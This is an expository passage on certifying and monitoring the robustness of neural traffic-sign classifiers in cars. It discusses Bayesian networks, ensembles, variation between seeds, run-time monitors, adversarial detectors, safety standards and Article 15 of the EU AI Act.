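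The sum is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound in the same way. Uncertain weights make the intervals wider. A pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6 stays in that range when multiplied by a fixed weight of 1, but multiplying it by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a range of 0.36 to 0.66.

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and certified a robustness above 0.98 in about 74% of them and below 0.05 in about 21%. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its advice was correct but not robust.

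A Bayesian network normally averages the probabilities from many sampled networks and chooses the class with the highest average. Wicker and colleagues call it decision robustness when this final answer stays correct for every allowed image. Decision robustness can differ from probabilistic robustness in either direction. Suppose each of four equally likely networks has its own adversarial perturbation, which the other three resist with high confidence. Probabilistic robustness is zero because every network can be fooled, but the average may still be right for every perturbation. In the other direction, suppose 60% of networks are robust but give the correct class, one of two, a probability of only 0.55, while an attack cuts the probability from the other 40% to 0.05. The average probability of the correct class is then 0.35, so the final answer is wrong although most of the networks are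 right.

The method computes a lower bound on the average score by multiplying each box's probability by the correct class's lowest possible score in that box, then adding the results. It counts the score as zero for weights outside the boxes. For example, if the boxes hold 95% of the probability and guarantee a score of at least 0.8, the lower bound is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Wicker and colleagues applied this to a network that distinguishes 50 km/h signs from construction warnings. For one speed-limit sign, allowing changes of up to 2 brightness levels, they report a lower bound of 0.81 on the averaged probability of "speed limit". With two classes, any probability above 0.5 decides the prediction, so no allowed change should alter it. They certified 53.8% of 250 test images, taking about 34 seconds per image. They also certified that the prediction stayed uncertain for nine out of ten foreign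 signs, with neither class reaching a probability of 0.55.

These certificates required a special form of robust training, which lowered accuracy to 72%. Ordinary Bayesian training reached 98%, but the method could not certify any images.

The paper's settings are also hard to reconcile with the 0.81. It describes three boxes extending three standard deviations on either side of the sampled weights, in a network with 471,000 weights. If the weights vary independently, the probability that all of them fall in such a box is at most 0.9973 to the power of 471,000, or about 10⁻⁵⁵³. A box would have to extend more than five standard deviations on either side to contain 90% of the probability. The published code may explain the difference, but until someone checks it, the example is better evidence of how the method works than of how robust the classifier is.

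### The copy that ships

The 0.95 is the probability of drawing a robust copy. Even an exact value is little help in judging a particular copy, which either has an adversarial example near the image or does not. Once the manufacturer has chosen a copy, a verifier can examine its weights directly.

The figures for many images can mislead in the same way. Suppose probabilistic robustness is 0.95 for each of 1,000 signs. Every copy might be vulnerable on 50 of the signs, or one copy in 20 might be vulnerable on all 1,000 and the others on none. A fleet that runs a single copy faces very different risks in the two cases.

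Ordinary training with different seeds also does not draw weights from a Bayesian posterior, so robustness under one distribution may not hold under the other. Engineers could estimate the share of robust copies by retraining, but with the tolerance above they might need 292 training runs, and the estimate still would not identify a robust copy.

The probability is more relevant if the car draws new weights for every frame, which turns differences between copies into run-time noise. In the example with one bad copy out of four, a car that picked a copy at random for each frame would misread a quarter of the frames, and voting over frames would then help. Using all four copies on every frame would still be better, because their majority is always right.

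### Gradients that cancel

Averaging over weights might also protect against attacks. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for this in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They model real photographs, which make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, as a thin surface in that space. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on the surface, so the gradient can only point away from it.

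The training data do not determine how the loss behaves away from the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for each set of weights there is another with the same loss and the opposite gradient in directions that lead off the surface. If one sampled network has a slope of +3 in some such direction and its counterpart has −3, their average is zero. The average gradient therefore gives an attacker no useful direction, even though each network is vulnerable on its own.

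The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, unlimited data, perfect training and a flat surface of images. A zero gradient at the original image does not rule out an adversarial example some distance away. Bortolussi and colleagues experimented with thousands of networks, including some on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They found that Bayesian networks resisted attacks, including those that do not use gradients, better than ordinary networks did. More accurate Bayesian networks also tended to be more robust.

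In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the public code behind earlier versions of this work and corrected errors in its attacks. The table shows the accuracy on attacked handwritten digits after these corrections.

| Bayesian method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One-step gradient | 96.0% | 11.6% |
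| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One-step gradient | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

One error was that the code applied the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, twice. In a ten-class task, this turns a probability of 100% into 23% and distorts the gradient. Very large scores also masked many of the gradients.

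The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks, when it should have used the gradient for the averaged prediction. Suppose nine of ten sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an attack has cut the tenth network's probability to 10⁻¹⁰. The average loss is about 2.4, the same as for a single network that gives the correct class a probability of 9%. But the averaged probability is 81%, so the final answer is still right. An attack on the average loss can keep targeting the network that is already wrong, while an attack on the averaged prediction has to change the others.

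Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, three kinds of Bayesian network were 4.2% to 5.3% accurate under PGD, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. The attack used only ten sampled networks at each step. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow for CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits it did no better than ordinary training.

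They dispute that the theory explains how real networks behave, but not that it holds for infinite ones. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, so random weights are not a reason to skip a defence such as adversarial training.

Training can account for uncertain weights and adversarial inputs together. Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, included worst-case input changes in Bayesian training. This certified robustness for up to 75% of handwritten digits at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and for up to 50% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of one brightness level. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on a modelled distribution of attacks, and in some versions half of each batch is clean images.

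### Uncertainty as an alarm

A Bayesian network might misread an attacked sign but report high uncertainty, so the car could reject the answer. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets in which half the images were attacked. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On this scale, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

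Their attack used 40 steps to make the answer wrong, then another 40 to reduce the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 the three Bayesian methods scored about 20%, so they mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Even plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, lowered the scores to 20–23%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on handwritten digits and 41% on pictures of clothing. When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacks with random noise of the same size per pixel, the CIFAR-10 networks stayed accurate and scored about 99%.

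*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalises the attack by letting the attacker choose a complete set of output probabilities. The attacker then searches for the input change that brings the network's average prediction as close as possible to those probabilities. The same method could make a car's network confident about a meaningless sign or uncertain about an ordinary one. If the car slows down or hands over control whenever its network is uncertain, an attacker might trigger that response without making the network misread any sign. The paper's basic attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

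### Ensembles and transfer between copies

An ensemble of copies trained with different seeds averages out mistakes that the copies don't share. Whether it also resists attack depends on transfer, meaning how well a perturbation designed for one copy works on another.

A linear example connects the two. Suppose that each copy's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that matching weights in different copies have a correlation of ρ. A perturbation designed for one copy then moves the score of another, on average, by a fraction ρ of its effect on the original. If the attacker knows all m copies and attacks their average, the effect compared with attacking a single copy is

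√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With ρ = 0.5, a transferred perturbation is half as effective. The attacker needs a budget 29% larger against an ensemble of five than against one copy, and at most 41% larger however many copies the ensemble has. With ρ = 0.1, five copies raise the required budget by 89%, so an ensemble is most useful when perturbations transfer badly. Even at ρ = 0.1, a transferred perturbation moves the score for a 224-by-224 colour image about 31 times as far as a typical random change with the same budget.

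Published measurements of transfer vary widely. In Mądry and colleagues' adversarial-training experiments, perturbations made on a separately trained network of the same design did more than half as much damage as those made with the attacked network's own weights. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports weak transfer between image networks used to predict brain activity, especially between standard ones. Those networks differed in more than their seeds, and the attacks targeted predicted brain responses instead of classes, so the result may not apply to copies of one sign classifier.

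*Epistemic Deep Learning* tests an ensemble, a Bayesian network and a single network under attack, but its attacks are mild. The one-step attack on handwritten digits used perturbation budgets of up to 0.05, a sixth of the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used. The repeated attack took ten steps of one brightness level each, so it could change a pixel by at most ten levels. An ensemble that withstood these attacks might still fail under a larger budget or more steps.

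An attacker who cannot see the shipped weights can train several copies of a similar network and design one perturbation against all of them. This favours perturbations that exploit weaknesses the copies share. Training with a new seed does not remove weaknesses that come from shared training images or a shared architecture.

### How much robustness varies between seeds

Measured robust accuracy can be almost as repeatable as ordinary accuracy. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) ran adversarial training five times on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have few images. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used attacks that can change a small number of pixels by any amount. For its four training methods, the standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.2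 and 0.7 percentage points.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found that certified robustness varied far more. The study trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten on images of possible frost on Mars, changing only the seed within each group. It then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove robustness for 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table compares the standard deviations between seeds, in percentage points.

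| Test | Average | Ordinary accuracy: standard deviation | Robustness: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, five adversarially trained networks | 22.3% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Certified digits, budget 0.006 | 81.6% | 0.06 | 22.3 |
| Certified digits, budget 0.007 | 54.3% | 0.06 | 28.9 |
| Certified digits, budget 0.008 | 22.3% | 0.06 | 20.5 |
| Certified Mars images, budget 0.0009 | 39.1% | 0.20 | 11.8 |

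Part of the contrast comes from the choice of budget. The average certified share of digits falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in the budget, so a seed that shifts the curve by 0.001 changes the share certified at 0.007 by about that much. Seeds may also affect how easily the verifier can analyse a network, as well as how far adversarial examples are from the image. A change of 0.007 is less than two brightness levels, and many of the unproved images may have no adversarial example that close.

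*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) supports this explanation. It measured how far an attack had to move an image for ordinary and robust digit classifiers, each trained with five seeds. This distance varied less across seeds for the same image than across images for the same network.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares the spread it found across seeds with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the 11 papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to report results from several seeds, but the study used networks with ordinary training, and networks designed for certification may vary less.

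A manufacturer could train ten copies and ship the one with the most certificates. To test this strategy, the study used a split like Jordan's, dividing the 100 images in half and correlating the copies' results on the two halves. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so a copy that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. For Mars images, it was as low as 0.311. The chosen copy's certificates remain valid for the images already checked, but its apparent advantage may disappear on new ones.

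## Monitoring, redundancy and safety assurance in operation

Even if a manufacturer ships the copy with the most certificates, it may not know which signs that copy will misread on the road. The rest of the car then has to detect doubtful answers and limit the harm from wrong ones. A run-time monitor is software that evaluates a network's answers while the car is driving. The table lists the main checks a monitor can make.

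| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | Noise or blur that leaves two classes nearly tied | Confident errors, including many attacks and unfamiliar signs |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Poor conditions that raise the error rate | Attacks in good conditions, and causes that nobody measures |
| Novelty detection | Objects that look unlike the training images | New objects that differ only in details the network ignores |
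| Statistical distance over a batch | Lasting changes, such as a new country or a worn camera | A single odd sign |
| Consistency over time | Errors that come and go between frames | A dirty lens, a sign this copy always misreads, a sticker that works from many angles |
| Agreement with other sensors or a map | Faults in one source | Causes that affect several sources at once |

### Confidence and calibration

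The easiest check to run uses the probability that the network gives its chosen class. A car might act on "stop" at 0.99 but check again at 0.6. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the answers given with probability p are right. Of 1,000 answers at 0.99, about 10 should be wrong. If 50 are wrong, the network is overconfident, and engineers can adjust its probabilities using a separate set of labelled images. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), comparatively few images are enough, but they must closely match what the car will encounter.

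Calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. A classifier that is right 92% of the time could report 0.92 for every image. It would be perfectly calibrated, but a car could not use that number to decide which answers to trust. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. If the error rate is e, reporting e for every image gives a score of e(1 − e), so an estimate is useful only if it scores lower.

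Another weakness is that the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, even for an unfamiliar sign. The network therefore always classifies a foreign sign as a German one, and it may give that class a high probability.

### The uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper estimates a network's error rate without changing the network, using the three layers of Kläs and Vollmer's scheme. A quality model measures conditions such as rain, darkness and blur. A scope model checks whether the car is where its builders intended it to be used, for example by comparing its satellite position with the borders of Germany. A decision tree then applies simple tests to the conditions to sort the images into groups with similar error rates. Engineers can read the tree and check that its tests make sense.

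Groß and colleagues allowed up to eight questions in a row and required at least 200 calibration images in every final group. They then calculated an upper limit on each group's error rate with 99.9% confidence. The smaller the group, the higher this limit is, even when the group contains no errors. It is 3.4% for an error-free group of 200 images, and a limit of 0.72% requires about 956 error-free images.

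Their extended wrapper also uses the earlier frames of the same sign, from which it computes four more quantities: the share of frames that agree with the majority vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the agreeing frames. With these, it could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of the answers. The table compares it with simpler ways of estimating the uncertainty of the voted answer. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

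| Estimate for the voted answer | Brier score | Overconfidence (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame's estimate only | 0.0498 | 39 |
| Product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 5,600 |
| Lowest estimate of any frame | 0.0481 | 180 |
| Highest estimate of any frame | 0.0588 | 0.5 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The vote was wrong 5.57% of the time, so reporting 5.57% for every sign would score 0.0526. Taking the highest estimate scores worse. It almost never understates the risk of error, but overstates it so often that a car using it would rarely accept a good answer. Of the four quantities, the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty were enough to reach the best score.

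The guarantee's 99.9% confidence level is too high if the calculation treats the calibration images as independent trials. The calibration set had 109,760 images but showed at most 392 physical signs, because each of its 392 series was copied under 28 weather and lens settings, with ten frames per copy. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on a test set of other series, but the same program had generated the weather defects in both sets. Groß and colleagues left out the scope model, so the experiment did not test foreign signs.

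The wrapper would probably put a clear-weather image of a sign with a sticker on it into one of the groups with the lowest error rate, because none of the measured conditions would be unusual. The limits also apply to only one trained copy of the network, so engineers would have to recalibrate the wrapper after retraining.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the edge of the domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which engineers specify that a system will work. The National Academies give the example of a system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather. A domain detector could identify the road from satellite positioning and use a camera to judge the light and look for fog. But the part that looks for fog may itself be a neural network, so the detector will sometimes be wrong about whether the car should be driving itself.

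Unfamiliar objects also appear inside the domain. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of known objects, but it can miss new objects because classifiers tend to represent only what they need to tell the training classes apart. If colour and outline are enough to separate the known signs, the network may ignore a small symbol in the corner, and the detector will then fail to flag a new sign that differs only in that symbol.

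A novelty detector's error rate is hard to measure because engineers who collect examples of something new usually train on them, after which the examples are no longer new. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but the measured error rate then depends on whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar situations the car will encounter. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment.

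Monitoring a batch of images is easier than monitoring a single image. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a method that compares recent images with the training set. It takes the values in the network's next-to-last layer, reduces them to a few combinations that keep at least 85% of the variation, and measures how far their distribution has shifted from that of the training images. One suitable measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If a value lies below 2 for 30% of the training images and 70% of the new ones, the distance is at least 0.4.

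To turn distances into error rates, the institute's engineers then added defects such as blur and fog to German traffic-sign images, formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, and fitted a curve relating distance to the share of wrong answers. The resulting uncertainty estimates ranged from 0 to 0.112 on ten new batches of signs and from 0.88 to 1.00 on ten batches of house numbers. In a similar test with a network that detects people, the estimates were at most 0.152 for familiar images and about 0.44 for street scenes from another collection.

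The first test was easy because house numbers look much less like German signs than Austrian signs do. A batch of 50 images is also larger than the benchmark's series of images for any one sign, so a single foreign sign would be mixed with ordinary ones, and the car would have passed it before the batch was complete. The method is better suited to deciding when a fleet needs recalibration or new training data.

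### Agreement between sensors and a map

Suppose the camera reads a speed limit as 80 and the map gives 50. A sticker on the sign cannot change the map, so the disagreement may reveal an attack, an ordinary misreading or a fault in this trained copy of the network. But the map may also be out of date or lack a temporary limit at roadworks, so the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source is correct.

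Lidar and radar cannot read the number on a road sign. Lidar can check whether there is a solid plate where the camera detects a sign, which would expose a sign projected onto a wall but not a sticker on a real sign. Radar is most useful for detecting obstacles, since it works in fog that blocks a camera's view. The sensors therefore back each other up for only some tasks, and a car with all three may still rely on the camera alone to read signs.

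The way the car combines two sensors determines which errors become rarer. Suppose that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and reports a nonexistent obstacle in one of every 1,000 clear scenes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 1 in a million | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors report it | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
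| At least two of three sensors report it | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |

These figures depend heavily on independence. Let q be the failure rate of each of two sensors and ρ the correlation between their failures. The probability that both fail is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.001 and no correlation, both fail together in one case in a million. A correlation of only 0.05 raises this to about 51 in a million. Fog that affects both camera and lidar can easily create such a correlation, and so can a common-mode failure in a single network that processes both signals. An attacker who feeds matching false data to each sensor creates it deliberately.

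Engineers often multiply the sensors' individual failure rates because the joint rate is hard to measure. By the counting rule for noise tests, ruling out a joint rate of 51 in a million takes about 59,000 independent trials without a joint failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If the engineers have run only a few thousand trials of each sensor, a claim of one in a million rests almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Once shared causes produce most joint failures, small gains in each sensor's accuracy help little, and separate hardware, training data and software help more.

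### Detectors for adversarial inputs

Because robust classification is so difficult, many researchers have instead tried to detect and reject altered images. Most of their detectors look for a statistical trace that attacks supposedly leave in the image or in the network's internal values. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and many of these missed adversarial images even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The traces came from particular attacks and were not intrinsic to adversarial images.

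Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed why success would have been surprising. Suppose that a detector is robust at a budget of 8 brightness levels. It classifies the original photograph correctly, and for every version within 8 levels it either gives the right class or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always answers and is robust at 4 levels:

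1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, return its class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 levels for one that it accepts, and return the class of that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph by up to 4 levels. The search is certain to find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is accepted and is within 4 levels of the changed one. Any image the search finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, and every accepted image in that range gets the right class, so the answer is right. In the theory of error-correcting codes, the same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

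The search covers too many images to be practical, so the new classifier is only theoretical. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at 4 levels can be turned into a detector that rejects an image whenever some other image within 4 levels gets a different class. An attacker who changes a photograph by 8 levels cannot get a wrong class accepted, because an image halfway between the original and the altered photograph would then need both the right class and the wrong one. The detector also rejects unaltered photographs near which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on unaltered photographs may be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

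Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Another implied a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 brightness levels, more than the 93.68% that Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network later achieved with no attack. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them.

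For defences with mathematical proofs, classification and detection were about as hard as the theory suggests. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4 levels, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8 levels.

The result leaves open the possibility of robust detection, but it shows that a robust detector would amount to a breakthrough in robust classification, unless the extra computation in the search makes classification much easier. Tramèr considers this exception unlikely because the evidence suggested that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robustness. The later gains of Bartoldson and colleagues took more images as well as more computation, and Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation only at inference.

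The proof also does not cover stickers, because it requires that two small changes add up to at most one change of twice the size. A small sticker in the top left corner and another in the bottom right alter two distant areas that no slightly larger sticker would cover. Detecting stickers may therefore be easier than classifying images that contain them, but this is not certain. A detector can also catch careless attackers, which has some value if most attackers are careless, and a map or second sensor can supply information that the altered image lacks.

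### After an alarm

A car can respond to doubt by slowing down, handing over to a driver or stopping. The right response depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and what each choice costs. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer causes 1,000 units of harm on average. Slowing down costs 1 unit in delay and risk to the traffic behind, and halves the harm. Stopping costs 50 units and avoids the harm altogether. If p is the probability of an error, the expected costs are

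carry on: 1,000p
slow down: 1 + 500p
stop: 50.

Slowing down is best for p between 0.2% and 9.8%, and stopping is best above that. The wrapper's lowest guaranteed limit is 0.72%, so even if its estimates are well calibrated, they are too coarse for this decision, and the car would slow down for every sign. The true error rate in the group with that limit may be lower, but to guarantee 0.2% the engineers would need about 3,450 calibration images in the group with no errors.

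Slowing down also gives the sensors more time, so it can reduce the uncertainty as well as the harm. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new to the system and looks able to move, the car should leave plenty of room.

Handing control to the driver works only when there is time. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres and passes the sign first. Handover suits problems that build up slowly, such as thickening fog or a lens that is getting dirty. A driverless car has no driver to take over, and it must use the same sensors that triggered the alarm to find a safe place to stop. Some designs switch to a simpler controller that engineers can verify, but that controller also needs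 reliable information about the road.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose one sign in 100,000 carries an adversarial sticker, and a detector flags 99% of those signs and 1% of ordinary ones. Among ten million signs, it flags 99 altered signs and about 100,000 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A car that passes 100 signs a day would have about one false alarm a day. Braking hard at every alarm would probably cause more accidents than the detector prevents, and if the car showed a warning light instead, drivers would learn to ignore it.

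### What the standards ask for

Standards for road vehicles largely treat accidental hazards and deliberate attacks as separate subjects. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a broken part, such as when a camera cannot read a sign against low sun. It requires manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, set acceptance criteria and test against them. It does not cover cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of safety work to machine learning in vehicles, including the choice of training data and monitoring in use.

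The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and Part 2 (2023) deals with formal methods, which include the verifiers' proofs. These proofs apply to both bounded noise and attacks.

A National Academies report, which is advice rather than a standard, recommends a broader set of evidence. Engineers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, including attacks, and set an accuracy target for each, so that good results in common scenarios could not offset poor results in rare ones. A separate team would collect its own test data and check calibration, novelty detection and resistance to attack. When cars encounter something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, engineers would collect both training and verification data for it before extending the system, so that there is new evidence for the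 retrained network.

They also cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. For a sign classifier, one claim might be that the rate of stop signs missed because of fog stays below a stated limit. The evidence would include the fog tests and the wrapper's calibration data.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

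The European Commission's *Article 15* legally requires high-risk AI systems in the European Union to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its environment and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data or ready-made components.

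In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 to research on noise and changed conditions, and paragraph 5 to research on adversarial robustness. They read paragraph 4 as slightly stricter because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attack. This may be because a manufacturer has less control over what attackers do. They also conclude that engineers must assess the sensors, the model and the other components individually before judging the whole system.

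Article 15 does not explicitly require evidence about retraining. Its closest provisions are a duty to perform consistently and a rule against harmful feedback in systems that keep learning in use. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "consistently" could mean low variance over time. They note that random starting weights and sampled data make some variation unavoidable, and that the Act does not define how much is acceptable. If consistency means stable accuracy, replacing a model with a separately trained copy of equal accuracy would comply, even if many individual predictions changed.

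Legislation has postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

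Cars fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists products with their own approval systems. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in such products, and Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the Act amends the approval laws. For motorcycles and other light vehicles, the amendment in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, expects specific rules for the car industry to follow. For a carmaker, the most important date is therefore when those rules take effect.

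### Whether undefined thresholds matter

Supporters of this approach can argue that a law should not set a numerical threshold. A classifier that only displays the speed limit to a driver needs less reliability than one that controls the brakes. A minimum robust accuracy set in 2017, when the best network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on a standard test, would look lenient now. The Act requires manufacturers to consider the state of the art, and technical standards, which can change more quickly than the law, can supply the details. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), says that the law defines outcomes and that standards are meant to give organisations a clear list of ways to comply.

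Most of the standards on that list do not exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Until the others appear, one manufacturer could test its classifier with a budget of 2 brightness levels and another with 8, and both could call the result appropriate, though neither budget covers a sticker. Nolte and colleagues add that the choice of accuracy measure can make the same model look more or less robust.

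The case for flexible thresholds is sound, but it does not justify leaving the test conditions unspecified. Regulators could let manufacturers choose their own targets and still require them to publish the attacks and their budgets, the weather conditions and the number of retrained copies behind each figure. Article 15 already requires manufacturers to declare accuracy and the metric they used, but not robustness. Even full disclosure would not make the components reliable enough. The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.
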